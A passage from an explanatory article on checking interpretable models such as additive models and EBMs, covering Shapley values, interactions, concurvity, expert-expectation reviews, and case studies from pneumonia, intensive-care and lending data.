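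This result holds only if the software explains the log-odds, because contributions to a probability depend on the order in which features are switched. The software must also fill in the features it hasn't yet switched without regard to the ones it has. Some versions instead use values typical of people who resemble A on the features already switched. If two features are always identical and the model uses only one, those versions give each feature half the credit, even though the unused feature's curve is flat.

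The match fails when features interact, even if both conditions hold. Suppose a black box adds 0.8 to the log-odds for applicants with both a missed payment and heavily used credit lines, and nothing for anyone else. Half of applicants have each characteristic, independently of the other, so a quarter have both and the average score is 0.2.

| Applicant has | Score | Shapley value, missed payment | Shapley value, credit lines |
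|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Heavy use only | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The same missed payment counts for +0.3 in one case and +0.1 in another, so no single curve can describe its effect. For the same reason, the points formed a scattered band when Bordt and von Luxburg plotted Shapley values against age for a model of people's incomes.

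A reviewer can test for interactions with four predictions. The reviewer swaps one feature between two applicants, then subtracts the sum of the two new scores from the sum of the two original scores. The result is zero for every pair of applicants and every feature only if the model is additive. For an applicant with both characteristics and one with neither, the black box above gives 0.8 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 0.8. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) turns this check into a training penalty.

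Di Cecco trained a small neural network on California house prices and penalized this quantity. A light penalty removed 91% of the interaction and raised the squared error only from about 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of it raised the error to 0.470, mostly because the effect of latitude on price depends on longitude. Much of the interaction that makes Shapley values hard to read may therefore add little accuracy, but some of it can be essential.

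### Effects hidden in a pair's table

Additive models with pairs have a related problem. Such a model could store the rule above entirely in the table for the pair, adding 0.8 if both characteristics are present. Both single-feature curves would be flat, and a missed payment would appear to have no effect of its own. Or the model could add 0.8 for a missed payment, add 0.8 for heavy use, and subtract 0.8 from anyone with at least one of the two. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but a missed payment would appear to have a large effect.

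*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing the version in which each pair's table contains only what the single features cannot explain. To do this, the software calculates the average of each row, weighted by how many applicants fall in each cell. It subtracts that average from the row and adds it to the curve of the feature that defines the rows. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. It then centres each curve as usual.

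In the example, purification gives a baseline of 0.2, a curve for each feature that runs from −0.2 to +0.2, and a table with +0.2 where the features are both present or both absent and −0.2 elsewhere. An applicant with both features still gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and an applicant with neither gets 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0. Each Shapley value in the table above is the feature's purified effect plus half of the pair's effect.

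The answer is unique only for a given population. If only a tenth of applicants used their credit lines heavily, the rise in the missed-payment curve would shrink from 0.4 to 0.08, though every prediction would stay the same. A lender therefore has to record which applicants it used for the weights, and the curves may look different if it purifies the same model again a few years later.

Lengerich and colleagues found that purification made a large difference. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification. Purification changes EBMs less because the software fits single features before pairs. In an intensive-care EBM, the curve for age barely moved, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs, changed noticeably.

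### Credit that can move between features

Purification divides an effect between a pair and its two features. It does not divide credit between two single features that carry the same information. This second problem is concurvity. If h₁(x₁) equals h₂(x₂) for every past applicant, then for any number c

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + c·h₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − c·h₂(x₂)]

so the developer can add to one curve and subtract from the other without affecting the fit.

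Suppose the curves for debt-to-income ratio and use of credit lines are straight lines, and every past applicant was as far above or below average on one as on the other. If each feature is measured in units of its average distance from the mean, the size of its slope equals its mean absolute contribution. All four models below fit the past data equally well because the two slopes add up to 0.65 in each.

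| Slope, debt-to-income ratio | Slope, use of credit lines | A's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 57% |
| 0 | 0.65 | 44% |
| 1.00 | −0.35 | 65% |

Debt-to-income ratio is the third most important feature in the first model, the most important in the second, and irrelevant in the third. In the fourth, heavier use of credit lines seems to make people safer borrowers. The models also disagree about applicant A, whose debt is 2 units above average and whose use of credit lines is 1.14 above, which breaks the old pattern. Concurvity can therefore affect both who gets a loan and how a reviewer explains the decision.

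Exact ties like this are rare, but near ties are enough to cause trouble. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, tested neural additive models on simulated data in which three features directly affected the outcome. When they replaced one of the three with a feature that only helped to generate it, the error rose from 0.528 to just 0.539, so accuracy would give a developer little basis for choosing between the two models.

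A table of correlations can miss a dependence between features. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one feature is a random number and the other is its absolute value. In lending, these might be the change in an applicant's balance and the size of that change, whether up or down. If rises and falls are equally common, the correlation can be zero, yet a V-shaped curve for the first feature reproduces the second exactly.

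More data helps only sometimes. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population from concurvity in a sample. If one feature is a function of another for everyone in the population, no amount of data can separate them. But two very flexible curves may happen to match on the applicants in a small sample, and a larger sample can reveal the difference, though more flexible curves require more applicants.

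Siems and colleagues showed how much the ranking can vary in real data. They trained the same neural additive model on California house prices 60 times, changing only the random starting values. The importance of median income, which had little correlation with the other features, hardly varied, but it varied much more for features that were strongly correlated with each other, such as a district's total numbers of households and bedrooms. The effects of households and population were large but mostly cancelled each other out.

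### Equally accurate models with different curves

The choice of algorithm matters too. Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting an additive model on ten datasets, with outcomes ranging from card fraud to deaths in intensive care. Four of the methods (EBMs, splines, boosted single-split trees and a method that favours flat curves) had average AUCs within 0.002 of one another.

Their curves were much less alike. For the Florida defendants, a spline model (AUC 0.743) showed a strong effect of race, while a modified EBM (AUC 0.745) showed almost none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while the method that favours flat curves (AUC 0.742) showed no effect. Some of the spline's steepness may come from overconfident extrapolation where there were few defendants.

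The training algorithm can affect how features rank. An ordinary EBM updates every feature in turn, but the modified EBM always updates the feature that reduces the error most, so a few strong features can absorb the effects of weaker ones. If race is correlated with a stronger feature, the curve for race may be nearly flat even though the predictions still vary with race. A reviewer who saw only that model might conclude that race didn't matter.

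Nobody knows the true curves in real data, so Chang and colleagues also ran tests that kept the real features but used new outcomes, generated from models whose curves they knew. Each algorithm tended to do best on outcomes from its own kind of model. EBMs showed a jump in risk at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Spline models had the largest gap between how well they predicted and how well they recovered the true curves. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models such as EBMs overall. Their paper came out of an internship at Microsoft Research, which develops EBMs, though the results also show EBMs' faults.

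### Searching all the good models

Comparing a few algorithms gives only a few of the possible answers. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to describe every additive model whose loss was within a chosen margin, often 1%, of the best. Their models used curves made of steps. If the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss is a bowl-shaped function of their heights, and an ellipsoid can approximate the region of models near the bottom of the bowl. The software can then search the ellipsoid for the models that rely least and most on a given feature.

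Measuring a feature's importance across the good models gives a range instead of a single figure. On a public diabetes dataset, glucose was the most important feature across these models and remained important even in the model that relied on it least. A reviewer can trust that finding much more than a ranking from one model. A minimum near zero is harder to interpret. In the concurvity example, debt-to-income ratio and use of credit lines both have a minimum of zero because either can replace the other, but a model that used neither would predict worse.

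Zhong and colleagues also looked at a sudden drop in an intensive-care model's curve for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Of 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 (about 70%) had the drop, but some of the others had a jump upward at the same point. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that part of the curve, so the curve's height there had almost no effect on the loss. The 70% is a share of the models in the ellipsoid, not the probability that the drop is real.

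More recent work found better agreement where data are plentiful. Di Cecco fitted additive models to California house prices using four quite different methods, three based on neural networks and one on single-split trees. The four methods produced matching curves for median income over its whole range, and for house age, latitude and longitude wherever there were many districts. The curves diverged mainly at extreme values of features such as average rooms per household, where there were few districts.

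Siems and colleagues found much less stable results with data from the same source. One likely reason is that they used totals, such as bedrooms, households and population, which all grow with district size, while Di Cecco used averages. If so, choosing features more carefully can prevent some concurvity. But Di Cecco's average numbers of rooms and bedrooms were still correlated above 0.8, and he warns that the methods may agree on such features partly because they all favour smooth curves.

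### Ways to make the ranking firmer

The simplest check is to refit the model on many random samples of the applicants. If debt-to-income ratio ranks above use of credit lines in 40 of 100 refits, the lender should report the two features as tied. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, an early study, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) refitted several kinds of readable model 50 times on each of ten datasets. Linear models were the most consistent in which features they used, and decision trees were among the least. The linear models' consistency is partly automatic, because many of them give every feature at least a little weight. Guidotti and Ruggieri proposed that developers routinely assess stability when building a model.

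Refitting shows how much the results depend on the sample, but every refit uses the same algorithm, with the same tendencies. In the concurvity example, an EBM would divide the credit in much the same way each time, so refitting would never produce the other three models in the table. Zhong and colleagues found that EBMs and logistic regressions fitted to random subsets of the data were often too similar to represent the full set of good models.

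Uncertainty bands computed from the spread between refits have the same limitation. They help show where a curve is based on few applicants, but a separate band around each curve doesn't show that raising one curve would require lowering another.

When related features are grouped, the reviewer doesn't have to divide the credit among them. The reviewer adds up each applicant's contributions from the group and takes the mean absolute value of the totals. For debt-to-income ratio and use of credit lines, this gives 0.65 in all four models in the concurvity table. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) uses grouping in a tool that looks for predictive patterns in DNA. Several of its models measured in different ways how often the letter C is followed by G, and the tool merged these features into one. On one task, that feature alone reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with at most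 0.87 for models with ten features. The tool also checks whether each finding still appears after refitting on half the data, whether it is associated with the outcome by itself, and whether removing it reduces accuracy.

A group's total is firmer than its members' separate figures, but it can't show which feature would still predict default if the link between them didn't hold, as happened with applicant A. Someone also has to decide which features belong together, and a group that mixes unrelated features may hide a strange effect in one of them.

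Siems and colleagues tried to prevent concurvity during training by adding a penalty to the prediction error:

penalty = λ × average of |correlation between f_i(x_i) and f_j(x_j)| over all pairs of features

The developer sets the strength of the penalty, λ. On the California data, the penalty reduced the average correlation between features' contributions from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made the importance figures more consistent, but raised the prediction error by about 10%. The method needs a model whose curves can change smoothly during training, such as a neural network, so it does not apply directly to the trees in an EBM.

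When two features are identical, the penalty pushes the model to use only one, chosen at random. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the model more often chose the feature that affected the outcome, but it sometimes chose the other. Zhang and colleagues note that the penalty removes only linear correlation. In their test, the two curves' contributions became less correlated but still depended on each other, so each feature's separate effect remained hard to read. A penalty that gives one feature most of the credit could also hide the role of another, as the modified EBM did with race.

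Zhang and colleagues would rather give experts several good models than use a penalty to pick one. An expert may know that one of two related features directly affects repayment while the other is only correlated with it, which accuracy alone cannot show. Choosing which models to show is difficult. Zhong and colleagues can generate thousands, and they note that people would need a well-designed display to make sense of them.

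## How is a learned effect checked against expert knowledge?

A bank that uses a credit model has to show that the model's feature effects fit what people in the business know about borrowers. Sudjianto and Zhang treat this check as part of judging a model's conceptual soundness. In their example, applicants with poorer credit scores should have a higher predicted risk of default. But a reviewer who looks at a curve first can easily rationalize its shape. After conducting interviews, Hong and colleagues proposed tools for a more orderly review, in which experts state what they expect, find where the model differs, gather evidence about each difference, and only then change the model.

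### Writing the expectations first

The hypothetical lender asks several credit officers to fill in a sheet before they see the curves. Each works alone so that the most senior officer's opinion doesn't determine the others' answers. The validator keeps each officer's original sheet as well as the version they agree on.

| Feature | Risk as it rises | Shape and thresholds | Highest minus lowest point (log-odds) | Reason |
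|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | Up | One step | 1.0 to 1.5 | Trouble paying tends to recur |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Up | Steeper above 40% | 0.8 to 1.5 | Less income is left for a new loan |
| Use of credit lines | Up | Steeper above 80% | 0.8 to 1.4 | Little is left to borrow in an emergency |
| Years at address | Down | Flat after ten years | 0.2 to 0.5 | Settled people have steadier finances |

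Few credit officers think in log-odds, so the validator can instead tell them that about 12 of every 100 average applicants default, and ask how many would default if they had also recently missed a payment. An answer of 25 means odds of 25 to 75, or log-odds of −1.1. That is 0.9 above the baseline of −2.0, so the officer expects the missed payment to contribute +0.9.

The reasons help the reviewer judge later how much to trust an expectation, especially one that includes a threshold. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that published cut-offs for measures such as heart function often reflect little more than the middle of the group studied. An officer's 40% threshold for debt-to-income ratio may likewise come from an old lending rule rather than from any change in borrowers' risk at 40%.

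In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) derived 126 rules from intensive-care records. Each rule describes a group of patients by a few features. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk of death relative to all patients on a five-point scale, without seeing how many had died, and took 41 minutes on average. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, published in 2026, applies a similar method to a warning system with 389 rules.

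A less strict approach is to agree beforehand only on what counts as a problem. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, had two senior physicians and the model's developer inspect the 85 feature effects of an EBM. The team looked for unfair differences in care, artifacts of how the hospital produced the data, contradictions of medical knowledge, and effects nobody could interpret. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per effect, and the team removed 18 of the 85. The team had not written down what it expected each curve to look like, so it judged whether a curve was plausible after seeing it.

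### Comparing the curve with the sheet

Suppose the lender has 20,000 past borrowers and the model has learned this effect for use of credit lines:

| Share of credit limit used | Share of borrowers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 35% | −0.40 |
| 20–40% | 25% | −0.14 |
| 40–60% | 15% | +0.20 |
| 60–80% | 12% | +0.40 |
| 80–95% | 10% | +0.82 |
| Above 95% | 3% | +0.50 |

The effect's size is about what the officers expected, and so is its direction until use passes 95%. Past that point, predicted risk falls from 24% to 18% for someone average on the other features.

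A reviewer also looks for sudden jumps and reversals in a curve. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) test a jump by replacing it with a straight line between the neighbouring points and measuring how much worse the curve then fits the recorded outcomes. They find reversals by looking for places where the slope changes sign, but search only for peaks, because a valley in a medical curve is usually the healthy range. Both tests use 100 refits on resampled data to show the uncertainty. A reviewer still needs to check a jump in an EBM against the raw outcomes, because tree-based models can produce steps where the true curve is smooth.

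A flat stretch in a learned effect may mean that the feature makes no difference there, or that the model had no data there. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found that a model predicted a flat, raised risk of death from pneumonia at heart rates between 38 and 125, which includes every normal resting rate. The dataset had no recorded heart rates in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because staff didn't record normal values, and these missing values were coded as zero. The flat stretch was only the model's interpolation between very low and very high heart rates. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the problem.

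Missing values therefore need their own code and their own step on the curve. Chen and colleagues divide that step's contribution by its standard error. A result beyond about ±2 means that people with missing values differ in risk from everyone else, and the reviewer should find out why. In simulations, the test detected about 90% of cases where whether a value was missing depended on the patient's other features. When values were missing at random, it raised a false alarm in at most 8% of cases. If the developer instead fills in missing values with the average, everyone with a missing value ends up at the same point on the curve. Chang and colleagues found an anomaly at such a point in an EBM's curve for blood oxygen, but smoother additive models did not show it.

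Experts can rarely say in advance how two features should jointly affect a prediction. The team in Hegselmann and colleagues' study could read the heat maps for all five pairs in its model but couldn't work out what they meant for patients, so it removed all five pairs. The invented lender's officers might write down only one expectation about pairs, that heavy use of credit lines matters more after a missed payment, and treat any other strong pair as a surprise.

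### Measuring a mismatch

A reversal matters more when more people fall on the part of the curve that runs opposite to what experts expect. Here that share is 3%, or 600 borrowers. Hegselmann and colleagues used a similar criterion, removing an effect only if the problem was clear and affected many patients.

The reviewer then compares the size of the reversal with its uncertainty. The drop is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If n is the number of borrowers in a step and p their default rate, the standard error of the difference between two steps is roughly

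√[1 / (n₁p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1 / (n₂p₂(1 − p₂))]

With 2,000 borrowers defaulting at 23.5% and 600 at 18.2%, the standard error of the drop in log-odds is 0.12, so the drop is 2.7 standard errors and its 95% range runs from about 0.09 to 0.55. The formula ignores the other features, so refitting the model on resampled borrowers gives a better estimate. If the lender had only 2,000 borrowers in all, 60 would be above 95% and the standard error would be 0.37, which is larger than the drop.

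A reviewer who checks many steps will also find some reversals that are due to chance. If 200 steps had no true effect, about five would go in the wrong direction by more than two standard errors.

One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees instead looked at how much accuracy the model lost when she forced a curve to go in the expected direction. A large loss suggests that the expectation is wrong or that something odd is happening in the data. A small loss is less informative. Forcing the credit-line curve never to fall would raise the average log loss (the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities) by only about 0.0002, because the drop affects only 600 borrowers. The reviewer should calculate the change in log loss for those borrowers separately.

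When experts have rated groups instead of drawing curves, the reviewer can rank the groups by the experts' average rating and by the recorded outcomes, then calculate the difference between each group's two ranks. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) divided this difference by the standard deviation of the experts' ratings, so that it counts for more when the experts agree. They asked 25 clinicians about 46 groups of children on ventilators. One group ranked 1st by outcomes and 43rd by the experts' ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.65, which gives (1 − 43) / 0.65, or about −65.

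### Finding the cause of a surprise

Several causes, alone or together, could explain the fall in risk above 95%. The reviewer starts with the checks that take the least effort.

A coding error would be visible in the records. If the lender's system shows a card with no recorded limit as 100% used, many of the 600 borrowers will have a value of exactly 100%, and comparing a few of their records with the original credit reports will show whether the limits were missing. Gennatas and colleagues found an error of this kind because clinicians expected patients with very low consciousness scores to die more often than they did. The hospital had given the lowest score to patients with breathing tubes, whose responses nobody could test. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

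Sparse data is unlikely to explain the drop, since 600 borrowers are above 95% and about 109 of them defaulted. The reviewer can still check whether the drop remains when the boundary moves to 93% or 97%, and whether it appears in separate years.

To test for a correlated feature, the reviewer compares the borrowers on either side of 95%. If those above it have much higher debt-to-income ratios, concurvity may have moved some of their risk to the debt-to-income curve, and the drop should shrink when the developer refits the model without that feature. The responsible feature may also be missing from the model, such as the size of the credit limit. In a study by Gennatas and colleagues, clinicians rated patients with good blood-oxygen readings as being at lower risk than the data showed. The team obtained a record of who had a breathing tube from a later version of the database. Among patients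 with high readings, 4.6% of those without a tube died, as the clinicians would have expected, but 13% of those with one did.

Treatment can reverse a learned risk curve by helping the people at greatest risk, as when hospitals give pneumonia patients with asthma faster care. Lengerich and colleagues simulated a risk that rises steadily without treatment. When doctors treated patients above a threshold, the recorded risk dropped there because the treatment worked. In real intensive care records, risk was highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and fell at severe levels. The researchers looked for a treatment that could explain the drop and found that the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. This supports the explanation, though they say only studies following new patients could establish it.

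The same check works for any threshold. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* found that doctors prescribed statins to 9.7% of patients with a heart-risk score of 19 and 18.1% of those with a score of 20, a treatment threshold. Suppose the invented lender's support team had called new borrowers above 95% and offered them lower instalments, and 240 of the 600 accepted. If 8% of those 240 and 25% of the other 360 defaulted, the overall default rate would be 18.2%, as in the data. Excluding the borrowers who accepted would remove the reversal, because the remaining 25% rate is slightly higher than the 23.5% just below the threshold.

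That comparison isn't conclusive, because people who accept help may already be more careful borrowers. It is fairer to compare everyone at 94% with everyone at 96%, whether or not they accepted. The two groups should be similar except for the offer, so a fall in defaults exactly where the offer begins would suggest that the offer caused it.

The way people were selected into the data can produce the same curve. The lender knows outcomes only for people it approved. If its officers approved applicants above 95% only when they had large savings, the 600 are unusually safe and a poor guide to the next applicant with a full credit card. Approval rates at each step would show whether officers had been stricter above 95%. The lender could learn how risky the missing people are from the credit records of refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, or by approving a small number of applicants at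 random. Selection can also be deliberate, as when Hegselmann and colleagues left out patients whom the hospital could not follow for three days, including those who went home, and accepted the bias in return for complete outcomes.

If none of this accounts for the drop, it may be a real effect that the officers didn't know about. It could come from people who put all their spending on a card with a low limit and pay it off every month. If so, the drop should occur mainly among borrowers who pay in full, and it should appear again in next year's data. Similarly, the clinicians in Gennatas and colleagues' study seem to have overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who had no other serious signs.

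### When a surprising curve is not an error

The credit-line curve describes past borrowers and doesn't show what would happen if applicant A paid off a card. A might pay it off with savings, which would leave less for an emergency, or with another loan, which would change the debt-to-income ratio. Similarly, years at address may predict repayment without causing it. An officer who objects that moving house doesn't cause default is right, but the objection doesn't show that the curve for years at address is wrong.

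Whether a mismatch with causal knowledge matters therefore depends on how the lender uses the prediction. If the lender keeps offering lower instalments to every borrower above 95%, the falling curve may predict defaults correctly. If the lender stops the offer, or decides that these borrowers are too safe to need it, the prediction fails. Lengerich and colleagues give a medical example in which an accurate model trained on intensive-care records rates severely high blood sodium as less dangerous than moderately high sodium, because doctors treat the severe cases aggressively. A hospital that used that ranking to decide whom to treat could withhold care from the patients who benefit most.

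Experts and models can also disagree because they are predicting different things. Digitale and colleagues asked clinicians whether children in each group had a better or worse chance of being successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later. In the most disputed group, the children had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians may have judged whether removing the breathing tube would succeed, but in the model's data, children whose doctors hadn't tried to remove it also counted as failures. The group's success rate was also unstable, at 0% in the training data and 20% and 40% in the two test sets. The lender's sheet should state exactly which outcome the officers are predicting, and whether each reason describes a cause or only a pattern.

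### Experts who explain too much or believe too firmly

Hegselmann and colleagues' team noticed that its members tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also relied more on the model when an effect was hard to interpret, although such effects deserve more suspicion.

A language model can make this check easier. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, gave EBM curves as text to GPT-4, which later models have long surpassed. It found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, and suggested both sparse data and more aggressive care as reasons why risk fell at high creatinine. The researchers then swapped the labels for sex in a Titanic survival model, so that men appeared more likely to survive. GPT-4 called the result counterintuitive and recommended further investigation, but also suggested that confounding variables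 might explain it. Bordt and colleagues say that experts must verify such answers, and a reviewer can use them as a list of causes to test. Saveliev and colleagues repeated a run in their DNA work without telling the language model which biological process it was studying, to reduce the influence of prior knowledge. The model reached the same main finding.

Writing expectations down can also give a mistaken belief more authority. A consultant told Hong and colleagues about clients' "superstitions", which the clients were sure were true and important. Most turned out to be right, but some were folk wisdom. Dividing by the spread of the experts' answers doesn't help, because when the experts share a mistake, the spread is small and the mistake gets more weight. A lender can reduce both dangers by requiring anyone who explains a surprise or wants to overrule the curve to name a check that could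 prove them wrong.

There is some evidence that experts' disagreement with a model can identify patterns that won't hold in other data. When Gennatas and colleagues dropped the rules that clinicians disputed most, the model did worse on patients from the original data but better on recoded records and on later patients. When they kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, performance fell. Digitale and colleagues found a smaller effect. Dropping the three most disputed rules raised the AUC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain they considered unlikely to matter clinically, and made no significant difference at the first. In both studies, the experts gave their ratings without seeing the outcomes. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the model's answers first, so it is unclear how much the blind rating contributed.

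## What have such checks found in medicine and lending?

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when researchers in a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression, because a less accurate program that generated readable if-then rules had produced the disturbing rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

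The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death described the data correctly, though doctors expected the opposite. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have turned away the people who most needed that care.

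Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using the kind of additive model that became the EBM. Their data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, and included 46 features from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

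| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

Medical experts had divided age and the other continuous features into ranges for the logistic regression. When the additive model was restricted to the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its small lead came from fitting its own curves. Accuracies this close are still common in medicine. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) fitted a neural network, boosted trees, an EBM and a spline-based logistic regression to each of two stroke outcomes, and all the AUCs were between 0.789 and 0.794.

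The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk. Lengerich and colleagues later measured the effect in the same records and found that asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18%, and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be the average 10.9%, asthma alone lowers the prediction to 8.9%. All three conditions together lower it to about 5%, roughly half the average, even though each is a reason for concern.

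### How a complex model can hide the same pattern

Patients with asthma really did die less often, so a model that used this pattern predicted better. Testing on held-back records could not expose the problem, because hospitals had treated those patients in the same way and the pattern improved predictions for them too.

In the logistic regression, the asthma pattern was a single negative coefficient, which the project team could change. In a neural network, the effect of asthma depends on many weights that also determine the effects of other features, and it can differ from patient to patient. Someone could have switched asthma on and off in the records and compared the predictions, but they would first have had to suspect that asthma was a problem.

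After the rule drew attention to asthma, the team could have repaired the network, for example by removing that feature. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team rejected the network because it might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to classify them as safe to send home. The worry was reasonable, since two decades later the additive model showed lower risk for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Post-hoc methods can now estimate an effect for every feature of a network, so a reviewer today would have a better chance of finding such patterns. However, an average effect can hide a pattern confined to a few patients.

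The evidence for this explanation is stronger for asthma than for lung disease or chest pain. The 1990s team knew where hospitals sent patients with asthma, but Caruana and colleagues only suspected that patients with the other two conditions had received earlier or more aggressive care. They also say that people with asthma would be at much higher risk outside hospital, but give no figures. Those figures could not have come from the records, which cover only patients admitted to hospital. The project needed to know how patients would do at home, and a model trained on these records can't show that, even with the asthma curve corrected.

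### Other odd curves in the hospital records

Some of the model's other surprising patterns came from how hospitals kept their records. Caruana and colleagues found the gap in recorded heart rates described earlier by looking at the heart-rate curve. Patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen had a lower risk than average, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked healthy.

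The age curve was flat up to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement at around 65 might have changed people's health insurance and how soon they sought care, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They attributed the drop after 100 to overfitting, since few patients were that old and the error bars were wide. A spline model fitted to the same records showed no such jumps and was less accurate, so they thought the extra detail was probably real. But a model can be more accurate overall and still be wrong about a particular jump, and Chang and colleagues showed that tree-based models can produce false ones.

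Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. It was about as accurate as LogitBoost but had 4,456 terms. At Hegselmann and colleagues' pace of three minutes a curve, a full review would take more than 200 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead examined the predictions for three patients and a few of the curves. One curve showed that people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year were less likely to be readmitted. Many of them were dialysis patients, who received regular care at their visits once or twice a week.

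### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues began with the same pneumonia records, which came from 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed roughly level up to 80. It also jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. Illness is unlikely to worsen suddenly at round numbers, so they suspected that doctors were starting or changing treatment at those values.

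A treatment threshold could cause a sudden drop in the risk curve. Suppose that without treatment the risk of death is 15% at a laboratory value of 3 and 20% at a value of 4. Suppose also that treatment keeps the risk at 15%. Doctors should then start treating at 3. If they wait until 4, patients between 3 and 4 face up to five percentage points of avoidable risk, and the recorded curve drops from 20% to 15% at 4.

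The researchers' simulations covered four ways a treatment might help, each under two ways doctors might apply a threshold, for eight cases in total. The curve could break suddenly when doctors followed the threshold strictly, and the break became a rounded peak when they followed it loosely. The simulations show that thresholds can produce these shapes, but other causes could too.

If the jumps come from medical practice, they should change when practice does. To test this, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to three successive versions of one hospital's intensive-care records, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 stays.

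| Feature | Oldest records | Later records |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL | Much smaller rise |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains |
| Blood sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Risk still falls |
| Creatinine | Weaker reversal at high values | Stronger reversal |

They also used the newest records to check which treatments patients had received. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at about the sodium level where risk began to fall, and the use of continuous dialysis rose with creatinine. Two widely used severity scores have a creatinine threshold of 3.5 mg/dL, near the level where risk peaked.

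The evidence that treatment thresholds shaped the curves is strongest for sodium and creatinine, where treatment records agree with the curves. For the jumps in the blood pressure and age curves, the evidence is mainly their shape and the fact that they occur at round numbers. The changes over time could also reflect a different mix of patients or changes in how patient data were recorded.

Even a confirmed link with treatment would not show that treating more patients would save lives. Many people with very high creatinine may have long-standing, stable kidney failure, and they differ from people whose kidneys have just begun to fail. An earlier version of the study, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), linked the creatinine pattern to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. The 2025 article doesn't repeat that estimate.

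### A bank's home-loan model

Lenders publish much less about what they find in their models. Sudjianto and Zhang give one of the more detailed accounts, although their model was the small ReLU network described earlier, not an additive model. They used mortgage records from 2004 to 2014. Fewer than 1% of the original records were defaults, but they kept the illustration simple by using equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. The features included the borrower's credit score, the forecast loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), missed payments, the interest rate and employment growth.

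As bankers would expect, the network's predicted risk fell as the credit score rose and increased with the loan-to-value ratio. But the network divided the loans poorly. The on-off patterns of its ten neurons sorted them into 62 groups, each with its own linear formula, and 14 of those groups contained either a single loan or only loans with the same outcome. A reviewer cannot check a formula against the outcome of one loan. With 20 features, the reviewer would also have 1,240 coefficients to read across the 62 formulas.

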